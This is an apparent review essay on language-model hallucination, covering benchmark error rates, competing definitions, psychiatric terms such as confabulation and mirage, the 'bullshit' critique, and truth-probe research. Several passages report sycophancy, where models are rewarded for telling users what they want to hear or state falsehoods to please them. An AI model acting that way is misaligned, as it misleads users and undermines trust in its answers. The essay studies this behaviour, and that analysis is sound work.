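The table shows the percentage of wrong answers, which the researchers call the hallucination rate, for two leading models of spring 2026. Both wrote out reasoning before answering.

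| Kind of question | GPT-5.5, grid | GPT-5.5, chess | GPT-5.5, terminal | Claude Opus 4.6, grid | Claude Opus 4.6, chess | Claude Opus 4.6, terminal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptual | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 1.7 | 22.7 | 9.5 |
| Memory | 5.9 | 0.0 | 2.8 | 3.8 | 2.1 | 10.2 |
| Causal | 25.3 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 25.2 | 48.0 | 10.4 |
| Uncertainty | 0.1 | not tested | 23.1 | 3.4 | not tested | 39.4 |
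| Compound | 2.7 | 0.0 | 1.9 | 4.7 | 6.0 | 9.4 |
| All questions | 5.0 | 0.3 | 5.9 | 6.4 | 24.7 | 15.7 |

In the grid worlds, GPT-5.5 incorrectly answered 0.4% of questions about direct observations and 25.3% of causal questions. Liu and colleagues conclude that leading models can answer questions about direct observations almost perfectly but still struggle to predict what will happen next. The claim about prediction is too broad for GPT-5.5, which got only about 1% of causal questions wrong in chess and in the terminal. Its difficulty seems to come from the grid worlds' unfamiliar mechanics. For example, a mechanism in one level has a permanent effect once triggered, but in another level with the same layout, the effect lasts only as long as the trigger does.

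The results for uncertainty show the opposite pattern. GPT-5.5 almost never failed these questions in the grid worlds but failed 23.1% of them in the terminal, where the relevant evidence may be scattered over tens of thousands of characters. The researchers interpret the terminal errors as failures to abstain, but that may not explain all of them. In both of the terminal examples they print, the correct answer to the uncertainty question is that the evidence contradicts the suggestion, not that the answer is unknown. One asks whether a saved model's weights reflect training on a certain file, when according to the record the script saved the weights without doing any training.

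Reasoning before answering cut GPT-5.5's error rate on chess questions from 48.3% to 0.3%. In the grid worlds, its error rate barely changed, from 4.8% without reasoning to 5.0% with it. Claude Sonnet 4.6's error rate on causal questions in the grid worlds rose from 19.7% to 24.0% when it reasoned. The researchers suggest that longer reasoning gives a model more chances to invent plausible intermediate steps, but they did not test this explanation.

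A single hallucination rate doesn't show such differences. Another model, Kimi K2.6, got 9.3% of all grid questions wrong, fewer than GPT-4o's 12.6%, but it got 47.4% of the causal questions wrong, compared with 29.0% for GPT-4o.

### Signs and notices

Some grid levels contain signposts and notice boards whose text is out of date or false. Under the conflict policy, the model should rely on what it has observed. Liu and colleagues report that models consistently followed the written text instead. In one level, a river carries objects along while a notice board still lists their original positions, and models used those positions instead of working out how far the objects had moved. In another, a signpost has three false claims about a room that the model can see, and even strong models partly accepted them.

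The chess test provides a cleaner comparison. The model always sees a correct diagram of the board, and in one version it also sees a line of standard chess notation with two pieces swapped. Adding this line raised GPT-5.5's error rate from 0.3% to 4.0%, and that of o3, an older reasoning model, from 2.0% to 6.0%. Some weaker models did slightly better with the faulty line, perhaps because the rest of it was correct and easier for them to read than the diagram.

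Another result in the same discussion does not support the claim about trust. In the level with the permanent mechanism, Claude Opus 4.6 without reasoning got 42.0% of questions wrong with an accurate notice explaining the rule and 28.4% wrong without one. A model that trusted an accurate notice would give better answers, so excessive trust cannot explain this. Liu and colleagues suggest that written rules can disrupt a model's reasoning whether or not the rules are accurate. But of the 15 models and settings they tested on this level, eight did better with the accurate notice, five did worse and two did the same.

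Results were similarly mixed on the level with a false notice. It uses the same layout, but the notice describes the gate's permanent mechanism as temporary. GPT-5.5 got 25.0% of questions wrong there, compared with 37.5% when the notice was accurate. As expected, OpenAI's o3 made more errors with the false notice, getting 31.2% wrong compared with 13.7% with the accurate one. Misleading text causes some errors, but the models were less consistent than the researchers' summary suggests.

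### Does a bluff count?

The formula compares an answer with a reference world but has no term for what the model has learned. Yet Liu and colleagues want to reserve "hallucination" for errors that come from an inaccurate internal picture of the world. They exclude incentive errors, in which a model may register its own uncertainty but has learned to answer confidently anyway. The project's web page, DegenAI Labs' *HalluWorld*, also separates hallucination from "incentive-driven overconfidence".

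Suppose two models answer "Murakami". The first has only the wrong name stored in its weights. The second has Fosse's win stored, but its developer rewarded it for agreeing with users, and this user has just praised Murakami. Both answers are false, so both are hallucinations under the formula, but only the first is a hallucination under the stated exclusion. To apply the exclusion, a researcher would need evidence about what happens inside the model, which the formula does not require.

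Later in the same paper, Liu and colleagues write, in line with the formula, that a model with an excellent internal picture could "still hallucinate by making overconfident statements under partial information". The two passages are hard to reconcile. The formula is the more useful of the two because an observer can apply it to any model's output. But under the formula, the confident guesses described by Kalai and colleagues are also hallucinations, whatever the model's internal picture.

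The exclusion also matters for interpreting test results, because *HalluWorld* reports rates of wrong answers, even though Liu and colleagues write that they "do not call every wrong answer a hallucination". A model that miscounts the captures in a long chess game receives the same label as one that invents a prizewinner. The test cannot show whether the cause was a faulty internal picture, a slip in calculation or a guess.

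### Inventions that nobody can check

A claim labelled "unknown" does not make an answer a hallucination. In another of Liu and colleagues' examples, a user asks for the capital of Freedonia, and a retrieved document states that Freedonia is fictional and has no real capital. The model answers that the capital is Freedstadt, on the eastern coast, and that the country has two million people. They label the two claims about the capital false and the claim about the population unknown. If the model had given only the population, the answer would not have been a hallucination, even though the model made up the figure.

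Many researchers would count such a claim as a hallucination. *A New Benchmark and Reverse Validation Method for Passage-level Hallucination Detection* (2023) reports that researchers working on large language models already used the word for both false statements and fabricated knowledge that nobody can verify. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) counts the claim that the Parisian tiger went extinct as an extrinsic hallucination. A judge using Liu and colleagues' definition would have to show that the claim is false, and an encyclopedia that does not mention Parisian tigers does not contradict it.

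This also leaves a gap in the attempt to unify the definitions. Ji and colleagues' survey defines an extrinsic hallucination as a claim that the source neither supports nor contradicts. If the source is the reference world, every such claim is unknown, so none counts as a hallucination under the new formula. The Juncker summary, which added his correct title and first name, would not count as hallucinated, and neither would a summary that added a false detail the article did not address.

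A researcher can settle whether unknown claims are false by declaring the reference world complete, so that anything missing from it counts as false. Liu and colleagues do this for the payment form by specifying that the page contains exactly the buttons in its code, which makes the claim about a "Submit" button false rather than unknown. They also declare the source complete in an example about a company that missed its sales forecast. In the article, the chief executive blames supply problems, and the model's summary adds that she praised the company's strong performance. They label this addition false because it contradicts her account of a shortfall. Without the rule, a judge could argue that she might have done both.

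Treating a world as complete, so that anything missing from it counts as false, works for a web page or a chessboard but works badly for an encyclopedia, which omits most true facts. Juncker's correct title would count as false if the article omitted it. A test based on an encyclopedia will therefore miss some invented claims or reject some true ones, depending on whether it treats the encyclopedia as complete.

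*HalluWorld* treats unknown matters more strictly than the definition does. One grid level has four sealed rooms that the model has never observed, and it tests whether the model says that it cannot tell what they contain. If the model guessed an object and happened to be right, the answer would pass under the definition because the claim is true, but it would fail a test that requires the model to abstain. Such a test measures whether the model had grounds for its answer, which is closer to what many people mean by hallucination.

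### Questions without a complete world

Most questions people ask a chat assistant have no complete reference world. Liu and colleagues accept this and recommend a limited substitute, such as a dated copy of Wikipedia, a set of clinical guidelines or a collection of documents. A judge then decides whether the answer is consistent with that reference, without claiming to establish absolute truth.

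Under this definition, a hallucination can be a true statement. If the chosen copy of Wikipedia contains an error, a model that gives the correct fact contradicts the reference. If the copy is from September 2023, it is true in the reference world that the latest Summer Olympics took place in Tokyo, no matter when the user asks. Liu and colleagues therefore want references to carry version numbers, and they list worlds that change during a conversation as a topic for further research.

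Researchers already make such choices. Ravichander and colleagues acknowledge that "truth can be pluralistic" and that sources may conflict, so they fix one source of truth for each task, such as the official package index for Python programs. Liu and colleagues compare existing tests, in their own terms, by how openly each one states these choices. They rate FavaBench highly because its search logs record what information the model had. They rate HaluEval lower because it is less clear which claims an answer makes and which facts should be used to check them.

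Liu and colleagues concede that conflict policies can be subjective when sources disagree, and that people can split an answer into claims in different ways. They reply that every test of hallucination already makes these decisions, and that their framework only requires researchers to state them. This is a good argument for better reporting, but it doesn't help determine which world a user had in mind, which is the hard part with a question about Holmes's address.

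### Replies to the calibration and retrieval views

Some researchers see hallucination mainly as a problem of confidence, in which models answer when they should abstain, and the guessing theory is based on this view. Liu and colleagues agree that abstaining helps but argue that it does not correct a wrong picture of the world. They give the example of a model that has to complete a web form but whose internal picture of the page omits the "Submit" button. A well-calibrated model will express uncertainty about how to continue, which avoids a false statement but leaves the form unsent.

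A model that abstains does not hallucinate under Liu and colleagues' definition. They therefore accept that better calibration could remove hallucinations, but add that it would not make the model more capable. Kalai and colleagues need not disagree, since they also hold that no model will ever answer every question correctly. The two groups differ mainly in whether they want developers to focus on getting models to admit uncertainty or on improving models' knowledge of the world.

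Others regard hallucination as a problem of access that retrieval or better memory could solve. In Liu and colleagues' terms, retrieval enlarges the view function, so it helps most when the model lacks a fact that some document contains. Liu and colleagues reply that a model can still misread a document or fail to resolve a conflict between the document and its memory. Retrieval also does not supply answers that a model has to work out for itself, such as whether birds could still fly if gravity doubled.

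The grid worlds offer some support for this reply. GPT-5.5 had its observations in context when it answered the causal questions, and it still got a quarter of them wrong. Liu and colleagues also say that retrieval greatly reduces hallucination in factual question answering but barely helps models that run code or navigate web pages, where the relevant world is the current state of a program. They do not report an experiment comparing these cases.

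A third objection is that translators, search engines and software agents need different remedies, so a shared definition has little practical value. Liu and colleagues answer that shared terms help explain results that otherwise look contradictory. For example, a new version of a model may write more faithful summaries while giving more false answers to factual questions. The reference world is the source article for summaries and the real world for factual questions, so an improvement in one need not carry over to the other.

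## Whether the comparison with human perception holds

All the definitions so far would work just as well with a different word. "Hallucination" is a psychiatric term for a false perception, so applying it to a model suggests that the model normally perceives the world and sometimes perceives it wrongly. Critics object to the word mainly for that reason and have proposed several alternatives.

### The psychiatric terms

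The French psychiatrist Jean-Étienne Esquirol brought the word "hallucination" into psychiatry in the early nineteenth century. Doctors already spoke of "visions", but that word didn't fit hearing or taste, and he wanted one term for all the senses. *Hallucinations and related concepts* (Telles-Correia, Moreira and Gonçalves, 2015) traces the word's later history and reports a definition of hallucination as an experience that resembles a perception but occurs without an appropriate stimulus, has the full force of a real perception, and cannot be controlled at will.

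The medical article *Hallucinations* (1908) distinguishes hallucinations from illusions with the example of someone looking into an empty street. Seeing a black object go past when nothing is there is a hallucination. If a piece of black cloth blows past and the person takes it for a dog, they have misread a real object, which is an illusion. A delusion is a false belief that does not depend on the senses.

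In a pseudohallucination, the person knows the experience is unreal. Nicolai, who published an account of his own visions in 1799, knew throughout that they were unreal. Psychiatrists have used the term "pseudohallucination" inconsistently, and some also apply it to images that lack the solidity of real objects.

*Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?* (de Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues, 2026) describes confabulations as false memories that fill gaps, most often in people with severe memory loss from conditions such as dementia. These people usually believe their memories and do not intend to deceive.

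| | Outside stimulus | What it seems like | Does the person believe it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | none | a perception | usually |
| Illusion | present but misread | a perception | often |
| Pseudohallucination | none | a perception | no |
| Delusion | not required | a belief | yes |
| Confabulation | not required | a memory | usually |

### Telling perception from imagination

Healthy people also have vivid mental images, but they can usually tell them from things they have seen. *The Generative Adversarial Brain* distinguishes reality testing, which applies to what a person is experiencing now, from reality monitoring, which applies to memories. The psychologists Marcia Johnson and Carol Raye published an influential account of reality monitoring in 1981. *The neural signature of reality‐monitoring* summarises a later version, in which memories carry no label of their source,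 so people infer it from cues. Memories of real events tend to have more sensory detail, while memories of imagined ones have more traces of the mental work that produced them.

Researchers test this ability with lists of words. *Neuroanatomical correlates of reality monitoring in patients with schizophrenia and auditory hallucinations* describes a version in which participants listen to eight words and imagine hearing eight others. They then see those 16 words mixed with eight new ones, and classify each as heard, imagined or new. *Is it inside my head?* (2026) used a similar task and found that 23 people with schizophrenia identified the source of imagined words less accurately than 24 healthy people. The groups did not differ significantly on heard or new words.

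Healthy people make such mistakes too. In an experiment by Perky, participants described objects while dim pictures of those objects appeared in front of them, and they mistook the pictures for their own imagination. *Subjective signal strength distinguishes reality from imagination* (2023) proposes that people judge an image to be real when its sensory signal crosses a threshold. A hallucination could then occur because an imagined image has an unusually strong signal or the threshold is too low.

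A language model has a comparable problem with sources. Its weights do not record which text taught it a claim, and de Boer and colleagues list poor source tracking among the parallels between models and people who confabulate. But it lacks the cues that people use. A model that learned both names from text cannot have less sensory detail for "Murakami" than for "Fosse". It would need another cue, such as how widely it spreads probability over different names.

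### What the surveys take from the analogy

Ji and colleagues quote Blom's definition of a hallucination as a percept that a waking person has "in the absence of an appropriate stimulus" from outside the body. They justify borrowing the word by arguing that hallucinated text reads fluently, appears to be grounded in a real context, and is hard to detect at first glance, just as a hallucination is hard to tell from a real perception. Huang and colleagues give the psychological meaning as perceiving something "absent in reality", but call the resemblance "loose". Li and colleagues trace the word to the Latin for wandering in the mind and write that hallucinations appear "vivid and real to the observer".

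These similarities describe the user's position more than the model's. A person who hallucinates is usually the one deceived, but when a model answers "Murakami", the answer deceives the user, who finds it natural and well founded. The similarities are no reason to think that anything seemed real to the model. The user has not misperceived anything either, since the words "Haruki Murakami" really are on the screen.

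Li and colleagues also credit Esquirol with defining hallucinations as "false perceptions occurring without any external stimulus". Telles-Correia and colleagues say that such attributions are common but mistaken. Esquirol thought that patients were convinced they were perceiving something when they were not, and that the images came from memory and imagination. His account requires a conviction but not a sensory disturbance, so it might seem to suit a language model better. However, an essay in Undark (2023) argues that a model has neither sense impressions nor beliefs in the conventional sense.

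*Hallucination or Confabulation?* (Smith, Greaves and Panch, 2023) makes the most direct objection, that a model has no sensory experiences and so cannot mistake one for reality. It describes the model as "making things up" rather than "seeing" something that is not there. United Nations University similarly objects that a hallucination implies a break from reality, while an AI "is not perceiving reality in the first place".

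The objection is sound for a model that takes only text. In the Nobel example, the question reaches the network intact, and the error is in the text the model generates in response. Maleki and colleagues report a similar argument by Søren Østergaard and Kristoffer Nielbo, who attribute such errors to training data and prompts rather than to a missing stimulus.

### Models that take images or sound

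Many current models also accept images. If such a model describes an object that is not in the picture, the error is closer to the original meaning of "hallucination", and the psychiatric distinctions become more useful. Reporting a dog in a photograph of an empty street resembles a hallucination, while mistaking a black cloth for a dog resembles an illusion.

Radiology provides a rough comparison of the two kinds of error. *Visual Large Language Models in Radiology* (2026) found that models fabricated findings in 74.4% of 2,520 assessments of medical images, but misidentified the type of scan or the body part in only 4.6%. Adding clinical information about the patient reduced the share with fabricated findings from 81.4% to 67.4%, so the text accompanying an image affected what the models reported in it.

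*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) put 200 questions about images to leading models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, without attaching the images. One question was "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" On average, the models confidently described the missing images more than 60% of the time. With extra instructions of the kind that researchers often use in evaluations, most models did so 90% to 100% of the time. When the researchers repeatedly asked Gemini 3 Pro for diagnoses from missing medical images, its answers often named serious conditions, such as melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment.

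Asadi and colleagues call this a mirage. They distinguish it from hallucination because the model invents an entire input, not just a detail, and may still give the right answer. Yet it is the closest match to Blom's definition, since the model describes a sight when there is no visual stimulus. It is even closer to Berrios's definition, quoted by Telles-Correia and colleagues, of hallucinations as "verbal reports of sensory experiences" that no relevant stimulus supports. A description of a missing X-ray is at least worded like such a report. But a psychiatrist has good reason to assume that a patient has sensory experiences, and a model's description alone does not justify the same assumption.

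One experiment in *Mirage* might suggest that the model forms something like an inner image. Asadi and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 questions from three image tests without the images. In one version they did not mention that the images were missing, and in the other they told the model and asked it to guess. It was less accurate on all three tests when asked to guess. They infer that the model works differently when it proceeds as if an image were present, and can then exploit hidden patterns in the questions.

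In another experiment, they trained a text-only model with 3 billion weights on questions about chest X-rays, with the X-rays removed. On new questions from the same test, it scored higher than the leading image models and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. Some of its explanations were indistinguishable from the reference explanations. A detailed account of an X-ray is therefore not evidence that a model has perceived or imagined one.

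De Boer and colleagues think that "hallucination" fits speech recognition better than text. Whisper, OpenAI's transcription program, sometimes inserts words that nobody spoke, especially when the recording contains silence or unclear speech. Similarly, people who hear voices are more likely than others to perceive words in ambiguous sounds. The researchers call the analogy "functional rather than experiential", because Whisper calculates which words are likely given a sound and does not hear anything.

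### Confabulation, fabrication and mirage

Smith et al. and de Boer et al. prefer "confabulation" for errors in text. The Undark essay calls it more apt than "hallucination" if the term has to come from psychiatry, but prefers "bullshitting". "Confabulation" means filling a gap with a plausible invention, and it does not imply a false perception. Smith et al. add that it does not imply consciousness, but this is doubtful, because people who confabulate ordinarily feel that they are remembering, so the word still suggests a mind.

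"Confabulation" also covers fewer errors than "hallucination". De Boer and colleagues do not apply it when a model repeats a mistake from its training text, because the model is then "simply misinformed". Researchers have given the word conflicting technical meanings, so adopting it would not end the confusion over terms.

"Fabrication" avoids the psychiatric associations of "hallucination" but suggests a motive. The University of Sussex blog post *Fakery, Fallacy and Faults, but the AI is no Fraud* (2024) objects that fabricating something means making it intentionally, and that people also use the word as a euphemism for dishonesty. It argues that language models have no sense of purpose and are neither honest nor dishonest.

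Anna Mills and Nate Angell propose "AI mirage", which they discussed on a podcast by information labs after comparing more than 80 alternatives. A mirage misleads the person looking at it, so the word correctly attributes the mistaken impression to the reader rather than the model. But a mirage does not state anything, whereas "Murakami won" is a false claim whether or not a reader believes it. Asadi and colleagues also use "mirage" in a narrower sense, so the word already has two meanings.

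According to the Center for Humanities Computing's *New article in Schizophrenia Bulletin*, Østergaard and Nielbo suggest the more specific labels "non sequitur" or "hasty generalization" for answers that the input or training data do not justify. They think precise labels could help researchers find the causes of errors. These terms suit the errors that Ravichander and colleagues attribute to over-generalisation, but they fit a wrongly recalled birthday less well because that answer contains no argument that could be fallacious.

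### Does every output count as a hallucination?

Other critics object to treating false answers as a special kind of output. In Northeastern University's *What are AI chatbots actually doing when they ‘hallucinate’?*, the computer scientist Usama Fayyad compares models to a phone's auto-complete and says they "do not know the difference between a correct sequence and an error". The Wire Science argues that ChatGPT is behaving as designed when it states that Mars has a population of 2.5 billion. Some people conclude that all of a model's output is hallucination, and that only a reader's judgment separates the true output from the false.

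A model generates true and false answers by the same procedure, but that does not make every answer a hallucination. De Boer and colleagues point out that human memory also reconstructs events from general knowledge as well as stored detail. The results are sometimes right and sometimes wrong, yet people do not call every memory a confabulation. An answer is also true or false regardless of the reader's judgment. The claim that Murakami had won the prize was false before anyone checked it. And if every output were called a hallucination, people would need another word for the answers that mislead them.

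The argument shows that a false answer need not be a malfunction, but not that the network computes true and false answers in the same way. Experiments could therefore test Fayyad's claim about what models know and the related charge that they are indifferent to truth.

### Stigma, minds and the case for keeping the word

Østergaard and Nielbo also consider the word stigmatizing. They argue, as Maleki and colleagues report, that it links the faults of AI with a symptom of mental illness, particularly schizophrenia, and could undermine efforts to reduce prejudice. Hatem, Simmons and Thornton (2023), in *A Call to Address AI "Hallucinations"*, share this concern and propose "AI misinformation" instead. The objection applies equally to "confabulation", but not to "mirage" or "misinformation".

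Another worry is that the word "hallucination" encourages people to attribute minds to machines. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) argues that fluent text already has this effect. The paper calls it linguistic pareidolia, by analogy with seeing faces in clouds, and warns that knowing the text comes from a program may not prevent it. Even an ordinary verb can contribute, as in "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France", which presents the program as a speaker.

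Defenders of the word "hallucination" can reply that it is established and does no harm if writers define it. Smith and colleagues concede that it is more widely understood than "confabulation" and more evocative. Computer science has borrowed mental terms before, and few people think that a computer with memory remembers things as a person does. Defenders can also cite the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who, as Freire and colleagues explain, observes that the practical way to predict a chess program's next move is often to say that it "wants" to protect its queen. Talking like this does not commit anyone to a view about what the program really is.

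This defence works well for a paper that defines the word. It is weaker for general use, because audits have found papers that use the word without defining it, and most users of chat assistants never read such papers. These users may reasonably take "hallucination" to mean a rare lapse in a system that otherwise perceives the facts, and trust its other answers more than they should.

### What a text-only model can fail to recognise

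Freire and colleagues describe a thought experiment by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller about how much a system could learn from text alone. A very intelligent octopus intercepts the messages between two stranded people, learns to predict what they will write, and eventually impersonates one of them. It can converse plausibly until a good reply requires connecting words to circumstances it cannot observe. Bender and Koller conclude that a system cannot learn the meaning of language from its form alone.

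Most people who know that Fosse won the Nobel Prize learned it from text or speech, without seeing the ceremony. The octopus's difficulty is therefore not the main one with the Nobel question, and a lack of senses does not explain why a model answers "Murakami".

There is also evidence that training a model on sequences of symbols can give it an internal picture of the things they describe. Freire and colleagues report an experiment in which researchers trained a model only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The model developed an internal representation of the board, and when the researchers altered it, the model's behaviour changed. Freire and colleagues caution that finding information inside a network does not prove that the model uses it reliably.

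Since a text-only model perceives nothing, its "failing to recognise reality" could mean that the picture it has built from text is wrong, which is how Liu and colleagues understand hallucination. It could also mean that the model states answers that merely sound likely as confidently as answers its training text supports. This second failure is the closest counterpart to a failure of reality monitoring. Someone who has read about Fosse's prize can often tell whether they are remembering the name or guessing it. A model could do this without any senses if its calculations differ between the two cases and training has taught it to answer accordingly.

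## Whether models register what is true

Some philosophers argue that a language model produces answers without regard to whether they are true. On their view, being true gives "Fosse" no advantage over "Murakami", and a model gets the Nobel question right only because true sentences are often likely. Researchers have found signals inside models that differ between true and false statements, but they disagree about what those signals represent.

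### The charge of indifference

The argument draws on Harry Frankfurt's essay *On Bullshit* (1986). A liar must keep track of the truth to hide it, while a bullshitter does not care what is true. A student who skipped the reading and talks in class to sound knowledgeable is bullshitting, even if some of the remarks happen to be right. In a passage that Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit* reprints, Frankfurt allows that a bullshitter may not deceive anyone about the facts, but adds: "What he does necessarily attempt to deceive us about is his enterprise."

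Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater applied this idea to chatbots in 2024. Their argument has four steps:

1. An utterance is bullshit if its speaker is indifferent to whether it is true.
2. Developers train a model to produce convincing, human-sounding text. Such text is often accurate, but accuracy is not the goal.
3. Either the model has intentions or it does not. If it has none, it does not intend to state truths. If it has some, they come from its function, which is to sound like a person.
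4. In both cases the model is indifferent to truth, so all its output is bullshit, including the correct answers.

*Output first*, Wyatt's slides for a talk, sets out two versions of the claim by Hicks and colleagues that models produce bullshit. Hard bullshit involves an intention to mislead the audience about what the speaker is up to, which soft bullshit lacks. Hicks and colleagues are sure that models produce the soft kind. Models produce the hard kind only if they have something like intentions, in which case imitating a human speaker might count as trying to pass for one. Hicks and colleagues accept that this version needs controversial assumptions about minds. In reply to the objection that a rock has no concern for truth either, they say that a rock does not produce text that looks like assertion.

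Routledge (2025), in *ChatGPT is not bullshit*, objects that Frankfurt's bullshitter has an ulterior motive. An actor rehearsing a script is indifferent to the truth of the lines, and nobody calls that bullshit. This is a good reason not to apply Frankfurt's moral criticism to models. But Hicks and colleagues define soft bullshit so that it requires no motive, so the objection does not show that models take account of truth.

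Routledge's other reply is that a model can track truth indirectly, about as well as its training allows. A compass needle responds to the Earth's magnetic field, yet it helps a traveller find geographic north. Similarly, a model predicts probable words, and the most probable word after "Shakespeare wrote Romeo and" makes the sentence true. Hicks and colleagues can accept much of this, because they grant that a bullshitter may be right more often than chance.

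Wyatt also reports three objections by Gunkel and Coghlan. First, developers fine-tune some models for correctness, and their answers do seem to follow the truth. Second, the comparison with a human bullshitter assumes a speaker who could care about truth, and a model may not be able to. Third, if every answer is bullshit, the word cannot be used to distinguish a list of five nonexistent articles from a critique that finds real flaws in a draft. Wyatt proposes judging the output instead, so that an assertion offered as a contribution to an inquiry is bullshit if and only if it furthers none of the inquiry's aims. "Murakami" would then be bullshit and "Fosse" would not. This definition requires no theory of what models intend, but it leaves open whether anything inside the model distinguishes the two names.

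Hicks and colleagues infer that models are indifferent to truth from the way developers build them, but this can be tested. A model might have to register whether a statement is true to predict the text that follows it. Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, give the example of "The sun orbits the Earth". A writer who states this is likely to add that it is an old misconception, while one who states that the Earth orbits the sun is more likely to go on to the other planets.

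### How a probe works

As a model processes a statement, each layer of its network produces a list of numbers called activations. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on these activations. They give the model many statements they know to be true or false, record the activations, and fit the probe to predict which statements are true, without changing the model's own weights. If the probe then classifies new statements well, the activations must contain some information that correlates with truth.

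A linear probe multiplies each activation by a fixed number and adds up the results. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, find those numbers by subtraction:

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

Here μ⁺ is the average of the activations for true statements, and μ⁻ is the average for false ones. Researchers call θ a truth direction. In an invented example, suppose each statement has only two activations, which average (3, 1) for true statements and (1, 1) for false ones. Then θ is (2, 0), so only the first activation affects the score. Now take a new statement with activations (2.5, 4). Its first activation is 0.5 above the midpoint between the two averages. Its score is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which is positive, so the probe classifies the statement as true.

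Researchers usually report a probe's success as its AUROC, the chance that it scores a randomly picked true statement above a randomly picked false one. The AUROC is 0 if the probe scores every false statement above every true one, 0.5 if it performs at chance, and 1 if it scores every true statement above every false one.

### The early experiments

Azaria and Mitchell compiled 6,084 true and false statements on six topics, including cities, animals and chemical elements. They made most of the false ones by taking a value from the wrong row of a table, for example giving hydrogen the atomic number 34. They trained a small neural network on a language model's activations for five topics and tested it on the sixth, so it could not succeed by learning facts about the test topic.

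The probe was right 71% of the time on average with OPT-6.7b, a model from Facebook, and 83% with Llama 2 7B. With OPT, its accuracy ranged from 61% on animals to 81% on cities. When the researchers instead showed OPT three or five labelled examples and asked it to judge the statements itself, it was right only 54% of the time. The activations apparently held information that did not reach the output. The comparison favours the probe, though, because it was trained on thousands of labelled examples.

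Critics soon found that such probes failed on statements containing "not". A probe trained only on statements like "The city of Denver is in Vietnam" may have learned to detect whether two names belong together. Marks and Tegmark therefore used three sizes of Llama 2 to test whether probes trained on one kind of statement worked on statements with different subjects and forms. In the two larger models, probes trained on comparisons such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" were more than 95% accurate on statements about the meanings of Spanish words.

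They also checked whether the probes were detecting likely text rather than truth. For statements about which country a city is in, the correlation between truth and likelihood was 0.85 in the largest model. For the negated statements it was −0.63, because the model's most probable ending for "The city of Paris is not in" is France, which makes the statement false. Probes trained to tell likely from unlikely text did worse than chance at identifying true statements on some sets where truth and likelihood conflict. Likelihood therefore cannot fully explain what the truth probes detect.

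In a last experiment, Marks and Tegmark gave the model two Spanish translations, each labelled true or false, then an unlabelled false one, and added θ to the activations for the unlabelled one. On their scale, 0 means that nothing changed, and 1 means that the model labelled the false statement true as confidently as it labels true statements. The best direction scored 0.85 in the model with 13 billion weights. So the output depends on these activations, at least when the task is to judge a statement. But a direction computed from likely and unlikely text, which was a poor guide to truth, still scored 0.70, and Marks and Tegmark could not explain why.

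These studies relied mostly on statements that the researchers supplied. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad and colleagues, 2024) examined models' own answers and found the signal concentrated in the tokens that give the answer itself, such as a name within a longer sentence. Some models consistently gave a wrong answer even though their activations favoured the right one. But a probe trained on one set of questions often failed on another, and Orgad and colleagues concluded that models have several signals related to truth rather than a universal one.

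### Whether probes carry over

High scores are common. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) reports an AUROC of at least 0.997 on HaluEval-QA, a widely used test, and of 0.904 to 0.925 on *TruthfulQA*. A nearly perfect score is suspect because, if the false answers in a test share a style, a probe can succeed by detecting that style.

*PARALLAX* (2026) compared published hallucination detectors. Five of the methods that read internal states did little better than chance. Azaria and Mitchell's probe was one of two that did well, with an average AUROC of 0.88 across twelve models on the HaluBench test. The other, DRIFT, did equally well there but scored only 0.73 on *TruthfulQA*.

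Probes have even more difficulty with new kinds of task. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that they fail when the new task differs markedly from the one they were trained on. Probes for different tasks had little in common, and combining several did not solve the problem. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) reaches the conclusion in its title and recommends always training a detector on one dataset and testing it on another. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) applied probes to altered versions of the statements in its datasets and concluded that the signal relies on "superficial resemblance".

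Some of these failures depend on which layer of the network is probed. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), a probe trained on plain factual statements was nearly perfect on such statements from the fourth layer on, but between the fourth and tenth layers its AUROC on negated statements was close to 0. It had apparently learned to detect something like whether two things belong together, which gives the wrong answer when the statement contains "not". In the middle layers, the same kind of probe handled both plain and negated statements.

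Model size also seems to matter. Marks and Tegmark found that statements with "larger than" and statements with "smaller than" had opposite truth directions in the Llama 2 model with 13 billion weights, but shared a truth direction in the model with 70 billion. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) likewise proposes that how well a probe handles negated statements depends more on the model than on the type of probe.

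*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) offers a way to reconcile the results. In Llama 3.3 70B, a probe trained on any one of five types of truth also worked on the other four, but none of these probes detected sycophantic lying, in which a model tells users what they want to hear. A single probe trained on all the types together did well on all of them. A shared direction therefore exists, but a narrow set of examples is not enough to find it. This evidence is limited, because success on the kinds of falsehood used in training does not show that a probe will detect a new kind.

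The same study found that representations of sycophantic lies were closer to those of other falsehoods in base models than in chat models. Post-training may therefore change how a model represents a falsehood as well as how often it states one.

### Familiar names and the default to decline

Truth probes mostly classify finished statements. To abstain, a model needs a signal before it writes an answer, and one candidate is whether it recognises the subject of the question.

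Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found a signal in Google's Gemma 2 models for whether the model recognises a name. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once. Some features were active for films, cities, songs and athletes that the model could recall facts about, and others for names it did not recognise. Strengthening the features for unfamiliar names made the chat model decline questions about well-known ones, and strengthening the features for familiar names made it invent details about unknown ones. The features came from the base model, so post-training appears to have taught the chat model to use an existing signal when declining questions.

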